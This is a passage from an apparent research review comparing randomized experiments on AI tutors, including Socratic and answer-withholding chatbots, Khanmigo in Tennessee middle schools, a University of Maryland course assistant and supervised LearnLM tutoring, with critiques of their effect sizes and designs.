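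The students then spent three weeks on a team project and could use a version of the chatbot without either kind of tutoring. Of the 52 who did so, 29 had used the Socratic tutor and 23 the prompt-refining tutor. Brender and colleagues classified 13 of the former Socratic users (45%) as mostly asking questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the others (17%). This matters because most students will eventually use a chatbot that has no guardrail. But students chose whether to use the chatbot. The two groups had also asked similar kinds of questions during the last lab session, and it isn't clear why a difference would appear only later.

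Project teams with more of these understanding-focused students did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who mostly asked for debugging help. This correlation doesn't show that the Socratic tutor raised the teams' marks.

Students rated the prompt-refining tutor higher for helping them learn (by 0.5 SD) and write useful prompts (by 0.6 SD). They also rated it about 0.5 SD higher for solving the task, but that difference could be chance once the researchers corrected for testing several ratings. Measured improvement, however, favored the other tutor. Brender and colleagues see this as a tradeoff between how usable a tutor seems and how well it teaches. The learning result is so uncertain, though, that the two tutors may have taught about equally well and students may have just preferred the more convenient one.

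### A second try after a mistake

Learners preferred the Socratic approach in an experiment where everyone had to try each problem before getting any help. In November 2026, Asher, Cao and Carvalho compared four kinds of feedback on wrong answers (*Turning Errors into Successes*, 2026). They recruited American adults through Prolific and kept only people who couldn't write an equation for the fence around a field with a river on one side. The final sample was 400 people with an average age of about 40.

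Participants practiced on three similar problems. In the first, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Each participant sketched the yard, typed an equation, and then received one of these kinds of feedback:

- **Correct answer:** the participant saw whether the equation was right, along with the correct one.
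- **Generic explanation:** the participant also saw a diagram and a prepared explanation of the correct equation.
- **Personalized explanation:** after a wrong answer, the participant saw all of this plus two or three sentences about the specific mistake, written on the spot by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.
- **Socratic tutoring:** the same model opened a chat and asked questions to lead the participant to the correct equation.

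In the researchers' sample tutoring conversation, the participant typed x + 2y = 500, leaving out one whole side because it had a gate. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y. When the tutor asked how the gate changed this, the participant removed a whole side again. The tutor then asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

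The tutor had the right answer from the start, and a separate program checked each equation. If the participant hadn't solved the problem after six replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it. Participants in the other three groups went straight to the next problem after reading their feedback.

Everyone then filled in a questionnaire and took a test without help. Three of the test questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a yard with two gates. Another had a missing side, like the fence by the river, and the last combined several features. The opinion ratings in the table show agreement on a six-point scale.

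| Measure | Correct answer | Generic explanation | Personalized explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: practiced skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Test: missing side | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Test: combined problem | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Practice time (minutes) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Session was frustrating | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Session was draining or took too much effort | 2.71 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 2.40 |
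| Feedback was helpful | 4.18 | 4.43 | 4.77 | 5.03 |
| Felt well prepared for the test | 3.80 | 3.85 | 4.14 | 4.67 |

On the practiced skills, the Socratic group scored about 9 percentage points, or 0.24 SD, above the average of the two explanation groups. This gap was barely statistically significant (p = .048). If Socratic tutoring made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20. The Socratic group had no reliable advantage on the other two kinds of question. Before the experiment, Asher and colleagues had publicly recorded their prediction that Socratic tutoring would have no benefit, so they had no obvious reason to analyze the data in its favor.

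Socratic tutoring also took nearly twice as long, so the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. Asher and colleagues expect Socratic tutoring would still work better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

The approval results are clearer than the test results. Participants in the study by Asher and colleagues found Socratic tutoring less draining and less frustrating than the explanations, by almost 0.4 SD each, and more interesting by a similar amount. They also rated its feedback as more helpful and felt better prepared for the test. The researchers had predicted that the extra time and effort would make Socratic tutoring feel more burdensome, and had worried that repeated questions would frustrate beginners. But it reduced the perceived burden most for people with the lowest pretest scores.

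The explanations were less successful. The three groups that received some form of explanation, including the Socratic group, rated their feedback 0.45 SD more helpful than the correct-answer group did. They also scored higher on the practiced skills, but that difference could be due to chance. The personalized explanations are the most striking case. People rated them well above the correct answer alone but scored almost the same on the test, 42% against 41%. A company that relied on these ratings would probably pay for personalized explanations and get no measurable gain in learning over giving the correct answer.

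### Why learners liked hints in one study and not in others

Asher's team and Bassner's team both asked whether the feedback was helpful. Socratic tutoring scored higher than explanations on this question, while Iris scored lower than ChatGPT, so the wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference.

A more important difference is the alternative to the hints. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, it was text telling people they were wrong, after which they moved on to another problem, whereas in Munich it was a chatbot that could finish the exercise. The first comparison shows that people would rather be led to the right equation than just read it after a failed attempt. It doesn't show that they would choose a Socratic tutor over an answer-giving assistant, because nobody in that experiment had an answer-giving assistant. Liu and colleagues recruited from the same website, and most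 of the people they gave an unrestricted assistant used it mainly for answers. But those people could already do simple fractions, whereas Asher and colleagues selected people who couldn't yet do the task.

Participants may also have accepted the tutor's questions more readily because they had to try first. The tutor could ask about an equation the participant had just written, and it started the conversation, so the participant didn't have to work out what to ask. A student who opens a chat to get an answer may see the same question as an obstacle. But trying first can't fully explain the high ratings, because the other three groups also had to do it.

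It probably also helped that each problem needed only one equation and that the Socratic tutor revealed the answer after six unsuccessful replies. Iris and the Swiss Socratic tutor never revealed the solution, and their students worked on longer programming tasks, where one unsolved error can block all the later steps. Those students also had a time limit, while the adults on Prolific could take as long as they needed.

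The explanation that fits the most evidence is that learners like the tool that helps them succeed at the exercise. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 131 of their 206 errors (64%) with the Socratic tutor's help, while the other groups had no chance to fix theirs. Within the Socratic group, each fixed error was associated with about 0.4 SD less frustration, 0.4 SD more interest and a better test score. This correlation may not be causal, since more able participants would fix more errors and might enjoy the session more anyway. But comparisons between tools show the same pattern. Munich students got higher exercise scores with ChatGPT and rated it higher. In Turkey, where GPT Base was often wrong, students got higher practice scores with GPT Tutor and, if anything, preferred it.

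The Swiss experiment fits less well, because by the second session students did about equally well on the programming tasks with either tutor but still rated the prompt-refining tutor higher. They may have based their ratings on how much effort each tutor required, or on their memory of the difficult first session.

If this explanation is right, hint-based tutors will probably not get higher approval than an assistant that gives accurate answers. Researchers could test this directly by adding a fifth group to Asher and colleagues' experiment, with a chatbot that gives the correct equation to anyone who asks, even before a first attempt.

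## Experiments in which freer access did no harm or raised scores

In Turkey and in Liu and colleagues' three experiments, learners who could get answers on request scored lower after the AI was taken away. Other researchers gave students equally free access to an assistant and found no drop in later scores, or even a rise. So withholding answers isn't always necessary, and comparing these experiments with those that found harm helps to explain when it might be.

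### An AI tutor beside the textbook

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) report an experiment with 334 university students in Berlin. Contrary to their prediction, students learned less from an AI tutor when they first had to read on their own.

Students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook. They then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the book or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer. One group had only the textbook. A second group had the textbook and the tutor side by side for the full 25 minutes. The third group had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor opened.

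The third group's access, which the researchers call "restricted," was limited in timing but not in answers. Both groups used the same tutor, which ran on GPT-4 and looked up relevant passages in the course text, and both could ask it anything. The experiment therefore compares early with late access rather than answers with hints.

Students with either kind of access scored 0.23 SD higher on average than students with only the textbook. The lead was 0.34 SD for students who had the tutor throughout and 0.13 SD for those who had to wait, though the smaller lead could be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .066). This is good reason to doubt that the delay helped, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

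Students who had the tutor from the start still read for almost six minutes on average before sending their first message, and they used the tutor more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as they got access and then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues suspect that questions had piled up during the wait and that students learn more when they can clear up confusion immediately. The message records fit this idea, but the experiment didn't test it.

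Students' opinions did not indicate that free access was the better design. Compared with the textbook group, students who had to wait enjoyed preparing for the test 0.31 SD more, and students with free access enjoyed it 0.20 SD more. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. Both AI groups were also more confident about their scores than the textbook group, by about the same amount. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, the average answers were between 15 and 17 minutes, far longer than the students with free access had waited.

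### Ordinary ChatGPT and an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested ordinary ChatGPT, without guardrails or advice on how to use it. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Everyone received a short introductory text and could search the web. About half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open on their computers.

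All the students then took a five-question test without help. The group with AI access averaged 63% and the group without it 56%, a difference of 0.27 SD. A March 2026 draft by Contractor and Reyes gives this difference as 0.25 SD. On a ten-question test a week later, the group with access led by about 5 percentage points, which was also 0.27 SD because scores on the longer test were less spread out. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The researchers estimate it at about 0.4 SD on both tests.

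Cheating explains some of the lead on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes calculate that it could account for at most a third. About 17% of the students with AI access broke the rules on the knowledge tests, according to proctors or the students themselves, compared with 5% of the others.

Students with access also enjoyed the task more, rating it 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.2 among those without access. Of those who used AI, 88% found it helpful. Students learned more with the unrestricted assistant but didn't notice it, as both groups rated their own knowledge almost identically after the session. In the experiment in Turkey, students who had used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less.

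According to the chat records, 57% of the students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain a concept, 31% to draft text and 17% to summarize the reading. Students with access studied for as long as the other group but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

Contractor and Reyes also used a language model to sort the conversations by whether ChatGPT had done the student's work or helped with it. In the first session, students who had ChatGPT do the work wrote better essays than the no-AI group, by 0.54 SD. When they wrote another essay a week later without AI, the advantage was gone (0.02 SD). Students who had used ChatGPT as a helper showed almost no advantage in the first essay and a possible one of 0.22 SD in the second.

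The two kinds of user differed less clearly on the knowledge tests. A week later, the helper group scored 0.29 SD above the students without AI, and the group that had handed over work scored 0.19 SD above them. The difference between the two AI groups is well within the margin of error, and, as in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, students chose how to use the AI. Still, the results show no sign that students who had ChatGPT write for them learned less about the topic than students without AI.

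### Exercises that the assistant could solve

Students in Berlin and at Middlebury were mostly trying to understand a text. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2025) used programming exercises, as in Munich, and the assistant could solve all of them.

Students at a German university worked through a 45-minute introduction to Python programming in 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Some students had GPT-3.5 in a chat window next to the exercises. Everyone took a 20-question coding test before the lesson and another after it, both without AI. They earned €1 for each question they solved on the second test.

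In the first experiment, with 107 students, the laboratory's software unexpectedly blocked copy and paste, so students had to type out anything they wanted to send to the chatbot or take from it. The researchers then ran a second experiment with 69 students, this time with copy and paste working.

| Average number of questions | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting blocked: exercises solved in the lesson | 15.1 | 16.3 |
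| Pasting blocked: improvement between tests | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Pasting allowed: exercises solved in the lesson | 14.3 | 18.0 |
| Pasting allowed: improvement between tests | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The only statistically significant difference was in the number of exercises solved when students could paste. The AI had no clear effect on learning in either experiment, but students with AI rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than expected from their improvement.

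When students could copy and paste, they sent the assistant nearly eight messages on average, up from between four and five. Almost all of the increase was in requests for solutions, and in 42% of these requests, the student hadn't yet tried the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but weakens their understanding of each, while asking for explanations deepens understanding. Lehmann's doctoral dissertation, *On the Effects of Complementary and Substitutive Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats this conclusion without qualification. The laboratory evidence for it is weak because the researchers inferred "understanding" from test scores after adjusting for how many exercises a student had solved, a number students can raise by pasting in solutions without learning anything.

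Suppose two students each finish 18 exercises, one working alone and the other pasting in the AI's solutions to four of them. The second student will probably do worse on the test. But pasting may not have done any harm, because without the AI this student might have finished only 14 exercises and learned just as much. When the researchers didn't adjust for the number of exercises finished, students who had asked for more explanations did no better on the test than those who had asked for fewer.

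Lehmann and colleagues have better evidence about the effect of giving students solutions. They studied the homework of 113 graduate students in programming courses at a Dutch university. Students whose earlier answers matched ChatGPT's more closely got lower grades on later questions. This could be because weaker students copy more, so the researchers also used ChatGPT's outages, which students couldn't control, to estimate the effect of copying. They found that copying did lower later grades.

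### Advice on how to use an assistant

If the way students use an assistant affects how much they learn, then good advice on using it should raise their scores even without a guardrail. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested this in an econometrics course at a selective Chilean university. Gallegos built a custom version of ChatGPT that contained notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. Every student could use it.

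Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points from 51%, and the average number of uses rose from 1.8 to 3.0. Midterm scores barely changed, with an estimated gain of 0.05 SD and a margin of error of more than 0.2 SD.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly assigned the students to new groups, and about half received three emails on how to use the assistant. The emails advised them to have it tutor them one step at a time and to check its answers, and included prompts for getting practice questions and feedback. These students scored about 0.2 SD higher on the final than the others, and their pass rate was 13 percentage points higher than the other group's 65%. The business students' exam had open-response and multiple-choice parts, and their gain came only from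 the open-response part.

The advice to use the assistant as a tutor raised students' approval of it as well as their scores. They rated its usefulness 5.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 among students who weren't sent the emails. Encouragement alone had no clear effect on this rating.

The two trials don't quite establish Gallegos's conclusion that guidance matters more than adoption. Both sets of messages increased use by about 11 percentage points, so the advice changed how much students used the assistant as well as how they used it. The difference between the two exam effects could be due to chance, and students had more at stake in the final. The emails may also have improved students' study habits directly. Because everyone had access, neither trial can show whether the assistant was better than no assistant.

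Hou and colleagues did include a group without AI in a smaller experiment, which Contractor and Reyes describe in their review of the research. The 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering from lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured method for writing prompts. The assistant alone made almost no difference to test scores (0.09 SD), while the assistant with the method raised them by 0.86 SD.

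### Why the results disagree

Contractor and Reyes combined their own results with those of 13 earlier randomized experiments, all with a withdrawal design, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. They suggest that losses tend to occur where the AI can do the practice for the learner.

The table applies this idea to the experiments in which learners had free access to an assistant that gave answers. It leaves out Liu and colleagues' first experiment because of the problem with its exclusions.

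| Experiment | Practice | Could the AI do it? | Test score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Mathematics exercises | Yes | −0.2 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second | Fraction problems | Yes | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, third | Reading questions | Yes | −0.42 SD |
| Munich, ChatGPT | Programming exercise | Yes | −0.01 SD |
| Lehmann and colleagues, pasting blocked | Python exercises | Yes | +0.1 SD |
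| Lehmann and colleagues, pasting allowed | Python exercises | Yes | +0.2 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, full access | Studying a textbook | No | +0.34 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studying a topic, writing an essay | Only the essay | +0.27 SD |

The figures for Lehmann and colleagues adjust for students' earlier test scores and backgrounds. Contractor and Reyes give larger figures, 0.25 and 0.42 SD, because they compare only final scores, and the AI groups started slightly ahead.

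All the clear losses come from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for students, and both clear gains come from studying material for a test. An assistant can summarize a chapter, but students still have to learn the summary for it to help them on the test. The Middlebury essays fit this explanation. The essay was the only thing ChatGPT could produce for students, and those who had it write the essay lost their advantage in writing once they had to write alone.

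The three programming experiments show that access to solutions doesn't always cause a measurable loss, but all three were too small to rule out a loss like the one in Turkey. Students in the Python lesson may also have gained from completing more of its 24 parts, which would offset some of the practice they missed. The data support this explanation but don't show how often it holds.

Whether the AI can complete the practice seems to matter more than the subject. Most of the table also fits the explanation that AI helps with reading and harms problem solving, but Liu and colleagues' third experiment found a loss with reading questions. Favoring the first explanation rests on that one small experiment.

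The timing of the tests can't explain the disagreement, because students in Berlin and at Middlebury were already ahead on tests taken right after studying. The losses may still fade with time. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which children learned to program with an AI that wrote code. These children did no better or worse than others at first, and a week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though the evidence for that lead is weak. The experiments in the table that found a loss had no later test to show whether it faded.

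Incentives might also matter, but none of these researchers varied them. Practice counted toward grades in Turkey, so copying helped students' grades, and Liu and colleagues' participants earned nothing extra by learning. In Berlin and in the Python lessons, students earned money for correct test answers, which gave them a reason to learn. Middlebury only partly fits this pattern, because students there earned lottery tickets for a good essay as well as for correct test answers. They had a reason to let ChatGPT write the essay, but test scores still rose.

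The findings conflict on how gains relate to prior knowledge. In Berlin, the gains appeared mainly among students who had scored low on the first test. At Middlebury, the quarter of students with the lowest grades gained almost nothing. Lehmann and colleagues report that students who knew more at the start benefited more, but they reported the opposite in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper. Their claim that AI harmed beginners also depends on adjusting for exercises solved. Without that adjustment, beginners did about as well with AI as without it. In Turkey, earlier grades made no clear difference. Each of these comparisons splits a fairly small sample, so some of the conflict may be due to chance.

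The gains in Berlin and at Middlebury may also be harder to get at home. Students in Berlin couldn't finish early, and those at Middlebury had little else to do and used nearly all of their 35 minutes. Contractor and Reyes warn that students often use AI to save time and may not spend the saved time learning. They cite research by Strömberg and colleagues, who found that AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores in Chinese secondary schools. Exam scores fell mainly among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it.

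## School and university trials of AI tutors

Most of the experiments so far lasted a few hours at most, and the learners were either supervised or paid. Over a school year, a tutor also has to keep students using it. Researchers have now tested AI tutors in ordinary classes, in trials lasting from one lesson to two years. Hint-based tutors mostly produced small gains, and in the longest trial students seldom asked the tutor for help.

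### Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons and exercises online, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026.

The trial took place in remedial mathematics sessions, which students with low test scores attend daily in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teacher-led practice, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, mathematics software. The trial therefore mostly compared Khan Academy and its tutor with other software and teaching.

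Khanmigo gave students hints, questions and small steps related to the exercise on the screen, but not answers. For most of the trial, students opened it by clicking an icon or a suggested request such as "Tutor Me." Chalkbeat, an education news site, pointed out that they had to seek its help themselves.

Students in the chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week on average. In the second year, those still in the remedial sessions practiced about 45 minutes a week. The researchers measured learning with MAP, a standardized test the district already gave every term. Over both years, students assigned to the program gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The difference was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, which was statistically significant.

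These averages include students who had stopped using the program because they had left the remedial sessions, often after their scores improved. On average, students spent 61% of the second year in the sessions. Dividing that year's gain by this share gives an estimated 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organization's founder, Sal Khan, calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on." But this estimate comes from the same scores as the 0.08 figure, and it is too high if students kept benefiting after they left. It also covers the whole program, not Khanmigo alone.

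The exercises probably produced most of the gain. Eames and colleagues, a team that included Oreopoulos, had already used the same test to estimate what students gain from Khan Academy without AI. They found a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that most efficiently turned practice into mastered skills. Oreopoulos and Low found 0.0072 SD per hour, which is between those two figures. But their margin of error runs from about zero to 0.015, so Khanmigo may still have added something.

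Among students in the program, those who mastered more skills each week gained more on the test. Those who chatted more with Khanmigo didn't gain more than others who had mastered the same number of skills. This comparison would hide any benefit that came from Khanmigo helping students master more skills, so it is weaker evidence against the tutor than it may appear.

### How often students asked Khanmigo for help

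For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students with records of about 100,000 exercises. Counting clicks on suggested requests, 96% of the students contacted Khanmigo at least once. The median student sent it a message on 33% of the days they practiced and during 14% of exercises. Even when they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful, the median student turned to Khanmigo only 17% of the time.

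Between the fall and spring of the second year, students in the remedial sessions increased their practice from 42 to 48 minutes a week, but their number of chats stayed at about 2.6. That average depends on a minority of frequent users, since about half of practicing students opened no chat in a typical week.

The researchers also sorted the messages by what they contained.

| Content of the message | Share |
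|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort reply, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, but a tutor that keeps asking questions will also get many such replies from students who are trying. The table does show that students rarely asked a mathematical question or explained a step. They didn't often demand the answer either, though some did, including one who had already gotten the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again. Such demands were only part of the 12.6%, whereas in Turkey about half or more of students' first messages to GPT Base asked for the answer or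 pasted in an exercise. When students didn't want to work through a problem with Khanmigo, they mostly didn't use it.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement, rather than access, limited the tutor's effect. They mention reliance on routine and reluctance to seek help as likely reasons for low engagement. Students may also have used Khanmigo less because it wouldn't give them answers. The trial can't separate these explanations because no students had a version that did.

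On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy began opening the Khanmigo chat automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. After the trial, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates Khanmigo throughout practice. *Access is Not Enough* describes a similar difficulty in getting students to use an AI reading program. In two trials, nearly half of the elementary school students left to use the program on their own never did, even though they had class time for it.

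### The same software with and without a tutor

A shorter experiment in the same district separated the effect of the tutor from that of the exercises, which the Khanmigo trial couldn't do. In late March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students spent a class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice program built for research on AI tutoring. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly assigned the students to a version with an AI tutor beside the exercises or a version without one. Both versions had the same videos, exercises, feedback and worked solutions. The tutor had guardrails meant to stop it from giving direct answers, and the program prompted students to use the tutor.

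The researchers also varied the rule for moving on. Under the *mastery rule*, students had to watch at least a minute of the video and then answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The other students could move on after trying one question. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the tutor to help more under the mastery rule, because students who had to solve the next question themselves would have a reason to understand their mistake.

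On its own, the mastery rule led students to practice more, but they didn't do clearly better on the test a week later. In the first exercise, students under this rule completed 4.6 more questions on average, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 28.7 percentage points. Some of the extra streaks may have come from having more attempts, since a student who keeps answering will sometimes get three in a row right without having learned much.

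Students with the AI tutor completed about one question fewer in the first exercise but correctly answered a larger share of the questions they reached. The difference was clearest after a mistake, when students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer, although they took longer to do so. Both effects were larger under the mastery rule.

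The test a week later showed a smaller benefit. Among students under the mastery rule, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question about the first exercise they had practiced. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practiced, so the AI group probably didn't just contain stronger students. The 3-point lead was only marginally significant, and it was the strongest of several comparisons the researchers made, which increases the risk that it was due to chance.

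The headline of FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* is therefore more confident than the test supports, though the article describes the gain as slight. Still, three points is about as much as students gained from practicing the topic at all, so if the result holds up, the tutor roughly doubled what they got from one short session. The tutor was also compared with software that already offered worked solutions, which is harder to beat than the textbooks and notes used for comparison in Turkey, where GPT Tutor brought no gain.

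### The University of Maryland's assistant

Many readers have taken a trial at the University of Maryland as evidence against AI tutoring. The university had developed an AI assistant for its course websites and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked Jing Liu, an education researcher there, to study the assistant before the rollout. Rice also co-wrote the resulting paper.

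In the fall of 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates, described in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. (This team is separate from the Liu and colleagues who ran the fraction experiments.) They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 of them to add an AI tutor, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor. Across all the courses, including those that were only similar, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the tutor, a difference that was not significant at the 5% level.

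This was mainly a trial of an answer-giving assistant. The default mode, direct instruction, provided a correct answer immediately. Instructors could choose a tutor mode that guided students toward the answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. The students' requests suggest that they treated the assistant as a source of answers. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical commentary on AI in schools, reports that of 3,460 requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% were for practice and test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own attempt.

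Students with access to the assistant were also less active on the course websites. In the same-course comparisons, page views were 0.37 SD lower, days of activity 0.51 SD lower, and participation in online activities, including quizzes, discussions and assignments, 0.90 SD lower. Some students may have asked the assistant about deadlines instead of looking them up, but this wouldn't explain why they did fewer quizzes and assignments. Grades fell by an estimated amount more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents hadn't gone to college, as for other students.

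### Bartanen's objection

The difficulty is that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant at all, and around 40% of these had just one session. Bartanen (2026) pointed out the low use in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, two weeks before Barshay's article. Most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses and clustered around exams.

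Bartanen, an education professor, argues that researchers should expect almost no effect on average grades when so few students use a tool. He says a large fall therefore lacks "face validity," meaning it isn't believable on its face. He also objects to the word "tutoring," because in most courses the instructor hadn't turned on the tutor mode and students mostly asked one-off questions.

Some arithmetic supports him. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of students used it, then an average fall of 0.37 SD would require users' grades to fall by about 2.5 SD. That would take a typical student almost to the bottom of the class. The 0.90 SD drop in participation would require a fall of 6 SD among users, which is hardly possible. (The share of users may have been somewhat different in the same-course comparisons, but it would have to be far higher to make these numbers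 plausible.)

If the assistant did lower grades, it must have affected students who never opened it. L O L G O P reports that grades were lower among these students too, and suggests that putting an assistant in the course made using AI seem more acceptable. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT, which was still just as easy to access. Instructors may also have changed how they taught once they had the assistant. In either case, the lower grades would be weak evidence about how students learn from the assistant itself.

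The difference may instead have come from the instructors, who each decide how strictly to grade and how many online quizzes to set. If a few of the 15 instructors with the assistant graded harder or set fewer quizzes, their students would have lower grades and less recorded participation whether or not anyone used AI. Random assignment evens out such differences when there are many instructors, but this trial had only 30, and the same-course comparisons use only some of them. The lower grades among students who never used the assistant fit this explanation just as well as the idea that the assistant changed the course for everyone.

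The working paper that Bartanen criticized was titled *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, and its abstract gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades. In a later version, the researchers replaced "AI Tutoring" in the title with "Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor" and added the weaker full-sample estimate to the abstract. It isn't clear whether they did this in response to Bartanen. The changes make the claim more accurate but don't explain how an assistant that few students opened could lower grades so much.

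Liu, Sweet and colleagues say their findings apply to the assistant as the instructors set it up, not to tutoring with more guidance. They also measured course grades rather than scores on an unassisted test. The trial is therefore poor evidence against hint-based tutors, and only weak evidence that answer-giving assistants harm learning. It is more informative about use. Most students ignored the Maryland assistant even though it gave answers, so guardrails can't be the only reason students don't use a tutor.

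### Socratic tutoring with a human supervisor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial in which students didn't have to decide whether to ask for help. The trial tested LearnLM, Google's family of models for learning, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. It ran in May and June 2025 on Eedi, a website where students work through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions.

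When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the website responded in one of three ways. Some students received a prewritten hint about their mistake. The others entered a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM. The researchers had instructed LearnLM to use Socratic tutoring to help students find their own mistake, and it had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. A human tutor read each message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students in the LearnLM chats were told that their tutor was human.

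| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question right after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Next unit's first question right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead of 10 percentage points over written hints is much larger than chance would explain. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a margin of error from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was really better. The results also show again that success with help is a poor predictor of later success. Students with a human tutor led those with written hints by about 26 points on their second try at the original question,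 but by only 4.5 points in the next unit.

The supervisors found few factual errors in LearnLM's messages and sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. A later review found only five factual errors and no harmful content. Of the supervisors' edits, 44.3%, or about one in nine of all messages, adjusted the pace to keep prolonged Socratic questioning from exasperating the student. Another 19.5% changed the tone, for example by removing emojis.

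All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised the problem of pace. One said that students often "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question, so the tutor overrode LearnLM's draft. Another described LearnLM asking students to explain an answer they had already gotten right, and imagined the typical reply: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The same tutors praised LearnLM's questions but thought it kept asking them for too long, and three said that supervising it had taught them something about teaching.

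The 66.2% is therefore the result of LearnLM working with a human supervisor, who shortened its questioning when a student had had enough. Without the supervisor, more students might have given up, or the extra questions might have taught them more, even if they liked the tutor less. No students used LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial can't show which would have happened.

Students who had chatted with a tutor rated the help 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 for written hints. These ratings are of little help here because only 27 students answered the survey, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and because the 3.9 combines ratings for LearnLM and the human tutors.

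Google has also tested Guided Learning, Gemini's study mode, in schools. According to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), an eight-week randomized trial included 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, and those with Guided Learning finished 0.26 SD ahead of a control group in mathematics. Google's researchers equated this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, a large figure that implies students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. The students who were already strongest gained the most, so the study mode may do less for students like those in Tennessee's remedial sessions.

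### What withholding answers has to do with it

The table sets the four main trials side by side.

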